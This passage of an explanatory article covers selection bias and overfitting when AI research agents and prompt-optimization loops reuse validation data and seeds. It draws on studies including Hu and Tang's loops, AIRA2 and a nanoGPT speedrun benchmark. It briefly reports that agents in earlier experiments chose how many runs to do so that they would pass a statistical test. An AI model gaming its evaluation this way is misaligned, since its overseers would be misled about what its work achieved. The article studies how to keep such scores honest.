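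In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one test set during the contest, while a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One likely reason is that similar models make similar mistakes. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared two versions of their own AutoML program, Orcetra. The original version scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result. It beat two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. The corrected version chose its model on separate validation data. On the 143 datasets they reran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over either competitor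 was no longer significant.

Choosing on the test data explains only a small part of this fall. When Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets both ways, choosing on the test data raised Orcetra's share of wins by 4.8 percentage points. Most of the rest came from unequal computing time. Under a nominal 60-second limit, the original version used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, while AutoGluon used 62.

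Zhang and Zhao also measured how the bias grew during a search. After two candidates, the best test score was 0.11 percentage points higher than the test score of the candidate that the validation data favored. After 80 candidates, the difference was 0.27 points. A calculation that treated the candidates' errors as independent gave an upper limit of 1.30 points, about five times as much. The candidates actually share most of their item error, which moves their scores together and so doesn't make one look better than another. Part of the difference also arises because the 1.30 points are the excess over an average candidate, while the 0.27 points are the excess over one that was already well chosen. The paper's figures still carry a notice that the corrected run is in progress, so the numbers may change.

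Some of these conditions also hold for agents that edit training recipes. Tweaked versions of one recipe make very similar mistakes, and a validation text of millions of bytes is large. Others have changed. Contests often limit how often people can submit, but autoresearch makes 12 submissions an hour, and Anthropic has let research agents submit to a test without any limit. An agent that adjusts one setting in small steps also relies almost entirely on the score, whereas human researchers take many of their ideas from theory or other people's papers.

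The size of the gains also matters. The ImageNet study compared models that often differed by whole percentage points, so slight overfitting would not have changed their order. For changes as small as the last ones in the Parameter Golf log, even slight overfitting to the validation text could decide which version looks better. The good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore reassuring mainly about large improvements.

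### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most direct test of validation-set reuse by an automated loop. Their loops edited instructions rather than training recipes. The model's weights never changed, so there was no training noise, and the seed determined only which questions a loop received and how the model sampled its rewrites.

The loops used small Qwen models on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on the same set of 16, 64 or 256 selection questions each time and kept the best version if it beat the current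 one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions.

In exploratory runs, the four mistakes came from the selection questions, so a larger selection set also gave the model more varied examples. For the main study, Hu and Tang drew the mistakes from a separate pool of 256 questions. They wrote down five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs and used eight new seeds for each main comparison. The table gives the results for keep-if-better in percentage points.

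| Model and task | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

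The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After correction for multiple comparisons, this reduction was significant in three of the four settings but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The clearest false gain was in the Banking77 loops with 16 questions, where selection scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

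A larger selection set reliably made the reported score more accurate, but it didn't always lead to a better instruction. The real gain increased only on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. The larger set also required 16 times as many evaluations.

The error grew during the run. With 16 questions, the excess of the selection score (after subtracting the starting instruction's own excess) averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Between the first and last of these periods, the average number of candidates scored so far, K, rose about eightfold. Growth with √K would have nearly tripled the error, and growth with √(log K) would have raised it by about 40%. It rose by about 80%, which is slower growth than in the worst case. This comparison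 is rough because the loops accepted fewer changes over time and a score on 16 questions soon approaches its maximum.

Hu and Tang also tried three stricter acceptance rules with 16 questions:

- A 5% significance test gave up most of the available improvement on TREC. It ended 7.4 points below keep-if-better for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one. Across eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted only two changes, compared with 22 under keep-if-better.
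- A Bayesian rule, which used the typical effects of rewrites in earlier pilot runs, ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher.
- A rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2.

The confirmation rule's final selection scores were still 10 to 18 points too high, partly because the loop reused the confirming half in every round. After a few rounds, those questions had influenced the choice of the current instruction and were no longer fresh. All three rules did better than keep-if-better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, so the rules themselves were reasonable. They helped mostly by accepting fewer changes, but lock-in may already make keep-if-better accept fewer changes when the selection set is reused.

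For the same reason, drawing new questions every round doesn't necessarily help. In one exploratory comparison with 64 questions and three seeds, the loops with new questions accepted 33 changes, while the loops that reused their questions accepted 16. A larger share of the 33 changes did harm, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused their questions. This result is only suggestive because the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from, but it fits the earlier point that fresh comparisons need a minimum margin.

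A well-tuned training recipe is more like an instruction that has already been through one search. Hu and Tang started new loops from the final instruction of an earlier loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so these figures are less reliable than those from the main study.

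### Prompt optimizers and a small audit

The same problem appears in two widely available programs for improving instructions. GEPA asks a language model to study failures on training examples and write better instructions. MIPROv2 writes candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. Both reuse one validation set throughout the search and return the candidate that scores best on it.

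With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. The implied gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the implied gain was 6.2 points, but the chosen instruction made performance 0.9 points worse. With 256 questions, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Yet the real gains were about the same for both sizes, apparently because a wider search made up for the noisier choice with 16 questions. A smaller validation set needs fewer evaluations per candidate, so GEPA could try more candidates. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, it collected 91 candidates with 16 questions and only 9 with 256.

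MIPROv2 had almost the same instructions to choose from with either set, so it could not compensate in this way. On TREC, its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, it used the small set to choose instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. This bias affects the scores that the programs use to make their choices, but not the published gains for GEPA, which come from separate test sets.

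A developer can correct the report without changing the search. Hu and Tang tested an audit that scored only the starting and current instructions on questions the loop had never used for selection. The table compares the resulting estimates of total gain for loops with 16 selection questions. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
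|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 new questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 new questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 new questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-question audit removes the bias using a tenth of the resources the search took. A single estimate is still off by almost as much as the average gain, so the audit can expose large false gains but is too noisy to confirm small real ones. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

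Shrinkage does well on average because its errors in different settings cancel. With keep-if-better, its bias in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage estimates noise from the differences between candidates, but all the candidates in a round share the current instruction's error, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

The 13 to 20 points come from tests with 16 questions, so we shouldn't expect a similar error on a validation text of 20 million bytes. The general pattern probably carries over to training recipes, since a training loop also compares each candidate with an incumbent that it chose on the same data. But Hu and Tang did not study code or agents, and training adds seed noise that their loops didn't have.

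### Reporting a result after the search

An audit of one winner measures how good that winner is. A company may instead want to know how much its tuning procedure usually gains, for instance to decide whether tuning is worth the cost. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SIREN, for reporting that gain.

SIREN starts after the search ends, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a set of questions that the search never used. It splits these questions randomly in half. It uses the scores on one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and the other half to measure the candidates' weighted average score. SIREN repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. It estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which requires no further model runs. The resulting interval accounts for noise in both the final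 scores and the candidates' weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions with 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets. The apparent winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. The worst case was random search on the law questions, where using the winner's score to judge whether tuning beat the default gave the right answer in only 15 of 44 comparisons, and using SIREN did so in 42. With the other search method on the same subject, each gave the right answer in 40.

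This comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value is the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the experiment's settings, a candidate that scores 5 points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and a real winner should be above it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule. Their results show that the two kinds of report can lead to different decisions, but the 1.0 to 3.1 points do not measure bias alone.

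SIREN can't recover a good change that the search rejected, because its guarantee covers only the shortlist. For training recipes, a developer could save the models from the 20 most promising runs and score them all on new text without retraining, but the scores would still partly depend on luck in each run's random seed.

### Long searches that seemed to overfit

Some earlier studies of AI research agents found that results on the test data got worse when the search ran too long, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIRA2* that the real cause was unreliable scoring. They test their system, developed mainly at Meta, on past Kaggle contests and measure the share of human contestants it would have beaten.

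In the older setup, each agent chose its own data split and reported its own score. A weak solution could win because its split was easy, and a bug in the scoring code could produce a perfect score that no later solution could beat. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead fixed the split once, hid the answers from the agents and had a separate program score the solutions. The agents trained on 80% of the data, the search used another 10% to compare solutions, and the last 10% was used only to choose the final one.

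With the older scoring, the average rank fell from the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 56.3rd after 72. With the new scoring, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The decline is well within its standard error of about 4 points, but the difference between the two methods is too large to be noise.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked for overfitting directly by choosing the final solution on the same 10% of the data that guided the search. The test rank still kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting to those data should have made the results increasingly bad. Choosing on the unused 10% instead made little difference. This is good evidence that longer searches did not hurt these agents. The experiment changed the split, the secrecy of the answers and the scoring program all at once, so it is less clear which part of the new scoring helped.

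The result doesn't contradict Hu and Tang, because the two studies measured different things. Hambardzumyan and colleagues asked whether the chosen solutions got worse as the search went on. Hu and Tang mainly found that the selection scores were too high, which can happen while the real results improve. On TREC, their loops with 16 questions gained about 14 points, but the selection scores still overstated final accuracy by about 17 points.

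The AIRA2 experiments also involved fairly few choices. On the slowest tasks, an agent with a single GPU can evaluate only about 1 to 20 solutions a day, so eight GPUs would evaluate a few hundred at most in three days. A loop with five-minute runs makes that many choices in a weekend on one GPU. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

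## Confirming a winner with fresh runs and fresh data

If a developer chooses a change before retraining it with new seeds, the luck in the new runs didn't affect the choice. That luck averages zero, so the new measured effect is right on average, even if the change was the luckiest of 10,000. The developer has to keep the result whatever it is, and should rerun the incumbent too in case its stored score was unlucky. A full check also needs fresh data, like the 64 new questions in Hu and Tang's audit, to remove any lucky fit to the validation text.

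Confirming a single winner corrects its reported gain but doesn't improve the choice, which has already been made. The developer can choose better by rerunning several promising changes and keeping the one that does best. Part of the bias then returns, because the fresh scores influence the choice.

### Dividing 1,000 runs between two stages

Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 runs. As in the earlier worked example, the noise is 1 unit, the tweaks' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and the baseline is well measured. In a two-stage plan, the agent runs 600 tweaks once each, then reruns the best 40 ten times each on new seeds. It picks the tweak with the best average over those ten reruns, ignoring the first-stage scores.

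The 40 finalists have an average first score of 2.17 units but an average true gain of only 0.434. Their true gains still differ, with a standard deviation of 0.455, and averaging ten runs leaves noise of 0.316. The fresh averages therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.455² + 0.316²) = 0.554. The best of 40 draws from a bell curve lies 2.161 standard deviations above the mean on average, so

expected measured gain = 0.434 + 2.161 × 0.554 = 1.63.

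True effects account for a share of about 0.675 of the variance among the fresh averages, so

expected true gain = 0.434 + 0.675 × 2.161 × 0.554 = 1.24.

The table compares this plan with other ways to spend the same budget. For plans with fresh runs, the last column gives the average over those runs.

| Plan | Winner's true gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tweaks once | 0.72 | 3.62 |
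| 990 tweaks once, then the winner ten more times | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 100 tweaks ten times | 1.06 | 1.48 |
| 800 tweaks once, then the best 20 ten more times | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 600 tweaks once, then the best 40 ten more times | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| 600 tweaks once, then the best 20 twenty more times | 1.26 | 1.44 |

The three plans with several finalists differ very little, so having a second stage matters more than the exact split. The best of 600 tweaks has a true gain of 1.55 units on average, and the plan with 40 finalists gets 80% of that.

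The winner's reported gain is still 0.39 units too high, compared with 2.90 when the agent tests 1,000 tweaks once. The developer can remove the remaining bias with the second formula, which shrinks the winner's fresh average toward the average of all the finalists. The developer can also run the winner ten more times and report only those runs, which gives an estimate that is right on average but has a standard error of 0.32 units. Including the first score with the fresh ones would make the reported gain less accurate, about 1.70 units too high, because the finalists' first scores all come from lucky draws or unusually good tweaks, mostly lucky draws.

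The two-stage plan also works when a few tweaks are very good. In the earlier population where one tweak in 100 gains 5 units and the rest do nothing, testing 1,000 tweaks once was the best single-stage plan. With 600 tweaks in the first stage, about six are good, and nearly all of them reach the final 40. The winner's true gain averages 4.99 units, almost the same as with the best single-stage plan. So a developer who doesn't know whether the effects have fat tails loses little by adding a second stage.

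Statisticians call this kind of problem best-arm identification, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has a fixed number of pulls and must then name the machine with the highest average payout. Winnings along the way don't count, just as a bad training run does the developer no harm beyond the compute it uses.

Successive halving, a well-known method, runs every tweak equally often, drops the worse half, and doubles the number of runs per tweak in the next round. With 128 tweaks and 128 runs per round, it takes seven rounds and 896 runs. Half the tweaks get a single run, while the last two get 64 runs each in the final round. In the worked example, the method can't gain more than 1.30 units on average, because that is the average true gain of the best of 128 tweaks. Dropping more than half after the first round would free up runs to test more tweaks at the start, as in the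 two-stage plan, which drops 14 out of every 15.

### When fresh seeds change the winner

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a second stage of this kind into an agent loop. The agent tuned small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. After each search, the program reran the leading configurations on ten new seeds. On both problems they tried, the configuration with the best single run lost to another configuration in the reruns.

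In the first problem, the spacecraft had to reach a target. The best of 57 experiments missed it by 0.094 meters, using a network 640 units wide. On fresh seeds, a network 512 units wide was more reliable, missing by an average of 0.101 meters. In the second problem, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and the agent ran 23 experiments. The apparent winner scored 0.33, where lower is better, but averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and replaced it.

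Jain and Linares accept a result only if its average on fresh seeds beats a fixed baseline configuration's by at least twice the seed noise and the spacecraft stays safe on every seed. Their two winners passed by 15.0 and 5.2 standard deviations. But the baselines were easy to beat, and the one in the first problem missed its target by about four meters. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that the later edits helped.

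A second stage can also give results that the winner's curse doesn't explain. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for extra rewards that help a learning agent solve puzzles in small grid worlds. One search used CMA-ES, a method that draws new candidates near the best earlier ones, and the other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates, with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then reran the top three from each search with ten fresh seeds per task. The scores are success rates averaged over training.

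| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the reruns, all three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, reversing the order of the two groups. The winner's curse would explain the falls, but it predicts that the random-search finalists would fall too, since they were also the best of 120. Metoyer points out that the reruns used different seeds from the search, so some sets of seeds may have been easier, and that differences between processors added noise. He tested neither explanation.

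The two groups of finalists were also run on different fresh seeds, which makes the second column a poor comparison of the methods. Metoyer later ran the winner from each search on the same 20 further seeds. Averaged over the two tasks, the CMA-ES winner scored 0.593 and the random-search winner 0.581. The random-search winner fell by about 0.05 from the 0.632 that got it chosen, and lost its lead. We should expect a fall after using a score to choose among three finalists, but one of this size could also be noise.

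### The eight-run rule of the nanoGPT speedrun

In one version of the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a validation loss of 3.28. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, reports 153 autonomous runs of this task by agents built on 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted over a week.

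An agent may test recipes in any way. To claim a record, it must run a script that trains the recipe eight times on seeds the agent can't change. A fixed program then accepts the claim if the average loss is below 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand.

That figure applies to a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28. The margin is 0.00141, and on a bell curve a one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to 3.09 standard errors. The average of eight runs must therefore have a standard error of about 0.00046, and a single run a standard deviation of about 0.0013. A recipe whose true average is 3.27859 passes half the time, so the rule also rejects some recipes that barely reach the target.

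The starting recipe qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter rule. The latest human claim, 2,600 steps, comes from the public contest. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps. By Prime Intellect's count, that closes 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, the share would be about 87%.

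A one-in-a-thousand risk is small for one claim but not for thousands. If agents submitted 3,000 recipes with a true average of exactly 3.28, about three would pass, and the chance of at least one passing would be 95%. The damage would be limited, because only recipes very close to the target have a real chance of passing by luck. A recipe that is worse than the target by just 0.0005 passes about once in 70,000 tries. The number of training runs required also helps, since 3,000 claims would take 24,000 runs.

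The rule tests whether a recipe reaches the target in a given number of steps, not whether each part of the recipe helps. An agent can set a valid record with a recipe that combines one strong change with three useless ones, and everyone who copies the recipe will then use all four.

### What the stronger agents did

Most of the agents in the Prime Intellect study found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in the agents' results to how they ran experiments and interpreted noisy scores.

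The instructions slightly overestimated the seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered the GPU noise between runs with the same seed, which was much smaller than the noise between seeds. Several agents then rebuilt their screening around comparisons on shared seeds. This doesn't prove that measuring noise improved the results, because a more capable model may be better at both.

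The stronger agents also used something close to a multistage plan. They tested a borderline result on three seeds instead of one, and ran eight only when their noise estimate suggested that the claim would pass. Weaker agents rejected whole families of ideas after one seed, or treated crashes in their own code as evidence against an idea. An agent using Grok 4.5 lost a useful normalization method twice because of its own scaling bugs.

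The better runs retested rejected ideas. Claude Opus 5 returned to a setting called β2 after the rest of the recipe had changed, and this time the new value set a record. Claude Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest was worth 31 steps. A change logged as "failed" under an old recipe may therefore still improve the current one.

The stronger agents also retested changes they had already accepted. After each addition, they removed the parts of the recipe one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two parts that had produced the previous record, because a new normalization step had made them useless.

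Agents had rarely done this on their own a few months earlier. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents over two weeks in spring. The agents tended to add parts without trying to remove earlier ones, and pruning rounds took only about 5% of the runs. One especially thorough round removed parts, some of them harmful, and retuned some settings, which lowered the record by about 20 steps.

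Removing parts one at a time can mislead when the parts depend on each other. In the first spacecraft problem, Jain and Linares found four edits that made no clear difference when reversed one at a time. Reversing all four together nearly doubled the average miss, from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so they kept the full recipe. In the docking problem, a recipe with only two of the agent's edits (more demonstrations and longer training) still passed the test. The learning rate had also looked important in that problem until they measured the noise with ten seeds rather than fewer. Pruning is a series of noisy comparisons, so the shortened recipe needs to be confirmed on fresh seeds as much as the original did.

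### Rerunning only the doubtful gains

A loop can save compute by accepting some changes immediately and confirming only the others. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) use such a rule in *AUTOSCIENTISTS* for a team of agents that share one incumbent, called the champion. They warn of "champion pollution", in which one lucky acceptance spoils all of the team's later comparisons.

Under their rule, a change with a measured gain of more than 2σ enters the recipe immediately. If the gain is between zero and 2σ, the agent reruns the change with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the champion. The agent rejects all other changes.

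Against a well-measured champion, a null change has a 2.3% chance of passing at once and a 47.7% chance of getting a second run, which it passes half the time. This lets through 26% of null changes, compared with 50% under keep-if-better. A change with a true gain of 1 unit passes 73% of the time instead of 84%. The rule removes about half of the false positives and requires about one extra run for every two null changes, but its false positive rate is still far above the 5% of an ordinary significance test. If luck has made the champion's stored score 1 unit too good, the rule is much stricter, and only 2.6% of null changes pass.

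The system estimates σ from the repeated runs that the rule produces, and stops updating the estimate after five pairs. An estimate from five pairs is typically off by about 30%. The pairs are also not a random sample, because the first run of each pair had to beat the champion.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on the five-minute *nanochat* task. It started from a recipe at 0.9777 bits per byte, accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, and reached 0.9730. A single autoresearch agent started from the same recipe and found no improvements in 100 experiments. The system's total gain of 0.0047 is far too large to come from one lucky run, since seed noise is about 0.0007. But at most six of the seven accepted improvements were useful changes, because one was a recalibration of the starting champion's noise level, apparently a new measurement rather than an edit to the recipe.

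### Choosing the best of several searches

Every agent run is itself a noisy experiment. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the most promising one. This saves compute, but each model's published result comes from its best run instead of a typical one.

Two runs with the same model and software ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If run results follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than the average run. The best of eight would be about 68 steps better, so a model with more runs would have an advantage even if it were no better than the others.

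The recipes are sound, because each record had to pass the eight-run test, but the bias affects conclusions about the models. After 24 hours, the best Fable 5 run was at 3,010 steps and the best Opus 5 run at 3,045, a smaller difference than Prime Intellect found between two runs of one model. Their final results are much further apart (2,726 and 2,920), but the Fable 5 run lasted 8.7 days and the Opus 5 run 2.9 days. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its benchmark is highly variable and argues only that the results separate the models into broad tiers.

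Researchers can easily use the wrong kind of noise for such comparisons. Gao and colleagues disabled parts of their system to find out which ones mattered. The full system ended at 0.9777 bits per byte, and a version whose agents couldn't reorganize their teams ended at 0.9794. They describe this difference as larger than twice the seed noise. But seed noise measures how much the result of one recipe varies, and repeating the whole search could also produce a different recipe. When they ran the full system three times, it ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The second result is slightly worse than the restricted version's, so the experiment doesn't show that reorganizing the teams helped.

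### Stopping when the average looks good

Checking the results after every run also spoils a confirmation that uses no significance test. Suppose a developer plans ten confirmation runs but stops as soon as the running average of a null change is above the baseline. For any symmetric noise, the chance that this happens within n runs is

1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The chance is 50% with one run, 69% with three and 82% with ten. If the developer always completes all ten runs and then looks at the average, it is 50%.

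In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect saw agents choose the number of runs that would let them pass the statistical test. Fixing the number at eight prevents this. A developer who wants to stop early can use one of the anytime-valid tests described above, which allow for checking the results repeatedly.

A developer who drops every tweak after one poor rerun makes the opposite error and loses many good ones, because a tweak with a true gain of 0.5 units scores below the baseline in 31% of single runs. Some agents in the spring experiment also stopped runs before training had finished. This can make a good optimizer look bad, because the loss often falls late in training, when the learning rate comes down.

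Leaving out bad reruns has the same effect as stopping at a good moment. Jain and Linares exclude a rerun if its training loss is more than twice that of the original run, because an overloaded computer may have cut the training short. The reason is sensible, but the rule could also hide that a configuration sometimes trains badly. It would be safer to exclude a run only when the computer logged a fault.

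### Using the same confirmation seeds again

Rerunning a winner on the same ten confirmation seeds adds almost no evidence, even though it looks like a second confirmation. The ten losses come out nearly the same as before because only the small GPU noise has changed.

In later rounds, an agent that reads the scores can also fit its settings to those seeds, just as it can to a reused validation text.

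Prime Intellect's eight fixed seeds stop an agent from resubmitting the same recipe until it gets a lucky set of seeds, but the agent can still submit many slightly different recipes and keep those that suit the eight seeds. A contest could keep the fixed seeds for ordinary claims and test the final record once on eight others. A lab could do the same at the end of a search, with seeds and validation text that no agent had used.

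### Scores that come from another model

Fresh seeds and data remove luck only if the score is right on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies cases where it isn't. Organizations often fit a model to past records, use it to find better decisions, and then estimate the gains with a model's predictions. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported such gains, 53 relied on predictions this way.

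A common safeguard is to split the data, fit one model on each half, and use one model to choose and the other to evaluate. This works if the models' errors are independent and average zero. But two models of the same kind often make the same mistakes. A model that is too simple misses the same pattern in both halves, and a flexible model's predictions shrink toward zero wherever data are scarce. The search picks decisions that the first model overrates, and the second model overrates them for the same reasons.

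Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above that of a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies of refugee placement had reported. The method can therefore produce an estimate of that size when there is no gain. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions.

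A training loop could have the same problem if a language model grades the outputs, or if a fitted curve predicts the final loss from the first few minutes of training. Suppose the evaluator's errors persist across runs and vary between tweaks as much as the true effects do, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. Then even with unlimited fresh runs, only half of the winner's measured gain is real on average. The remedy is to measure the outcome directly at least once, such as by finishing the training run or having people grade a sample of the answers.

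A simulation can mislead a search even if nobody fitted it to data. In the speedrun study, Kimi K3 used a small simulation to tune the coefficients of Newton–Schulz, a calculation that the optimizer Muon applies to its updates. The new coefficients looked much better in the simulation, but in real training runs the loss was 3.28895 with them and 3.28684 with the standard ones. If the two runs had different seeds, that difference is only a little more than one standard deviation. The real runs therefore didn't support the simulated gain, but they didn't settle whether the new coefficients were worse.

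## Whether a confirmed gain holds on a larger model or another task

Retesting with fresh seeds and data can show that a change helps in the setting where the developer tested it. In most loops that setting is a proxy, such as a 12-layer model trained for five minutes, while the developer wants to improve a much larger model that trains for weeks. Some changes help only in the small setting. Halving the depth on Zanolini and Le's Mac mini gained about nine standard deviations, probably because a smaller network can make more updates in five minutes. With weeks of training, the deeper network might well be better.

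The true effect of a change on the proxy therefore has two parts:

true effect on the proxy = transferable part + proxy-specific part.

The transferable part of a confirmed gain also appears on the target, the model or task that the developer cares about. The proxy-specific part comes from something peculiar to the small setting, such as the short run or the format of one benchmark. Running more seeds doesn't remove it, because it is the same in every run. Since the loop picks the changes with the highest proxy scores, it favors those with a large proxy-specific part. This second winner's curse remains even if the developer measures every proxy effect perfectly.

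### How much of a proxy gain carries over

In the running example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 units. Suppose that the transferable parts have a standard deviation of 0.3 units and the proxy-specific parts 0.4, and that the two are independent and average zero. Variances add up, and 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5², so the proxy effects are spread out exactly as before. If both parts follow bell curves, the share of a perfectly measured proxy gain that carries over is, on average,

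0.3²/(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.09/0.25 = 36%.

This is the formula for reliability with the proxy-specific part in place of noise. A change that truly gains 1 unit on the proxy gains an average of 0.36 units on the target. The standard deviation around that average is 0.24 units, so about 7% of such changes make the target worse.

Noise further reduces how much of a measured gain carries over to the target. After a single run, only 0.09/1.25, or about 7%, does. The table shows how the winners of three searches did on the proxy and on the target.

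| How the loop finds the winner | Measured gain on the proxy | True gain on the proxy | Average gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tweaks once | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 600 tweaks once, then the best 40 ten more times | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 tweaks with unlimited seeds | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.58 |

Confirmation runs still help, raising the gain on the target from 0.26 units to 0.45. But even unlimited seeds don't find the best tweak for the target, which would gain 0.97 units there. That tweak's proxy gain also averages 0.97 units, because it wasn't selected for a high proxy-specific part. A tweak with that gain would rank only about 26th of the 1,000 on the proxy.

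The split into 0.3 and 0.4 is illustrative. A developer could estimate the real split by training a sample of changes at both sizes and measuring how much the target gain rises for each unit of proxy gain. The target may also have peculiarities of its own, which make individual results less predictable but don't bias the average, because the search didn't select changes based on them.

Testing a single change on the target takes many runs. In the earlier example, 26 of 700 tweaks passed a threshold of 2 units, with a total true gain of about 13 units. On the target, they would gain about 4.5 units together, or less than 0.2 units each. If seed noise on the target is also 1 unit, confirming one average change would take about 400 runs with it and 400 without, while confirming the combined gain of all 26 would take one run of each kind. This is a good reason to stack the changes, as Karpathy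 did for his larger-model check, although about seven of the 26 would make the target worse.

A change that fails on the target may be a false positive, with no real benefit even on the proxy, or it may be a real improvement on the proxy that doesn't transfer. Rerunning the change on the proxy with new seeds distinguishes the two cases. If the gain disappears, it was probably luck, and the loop needs more runs or a stricter threshold. If the gain remains, the developer needs a better proxy or different settings on the target. A gain that holds only on the proxy is still useful to anyone who trains small models.

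### Optimizers that lose their lead

Research on optimizers shows how hard it can be to tell why a gain has shrunk. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, one setting at a time, and accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003.

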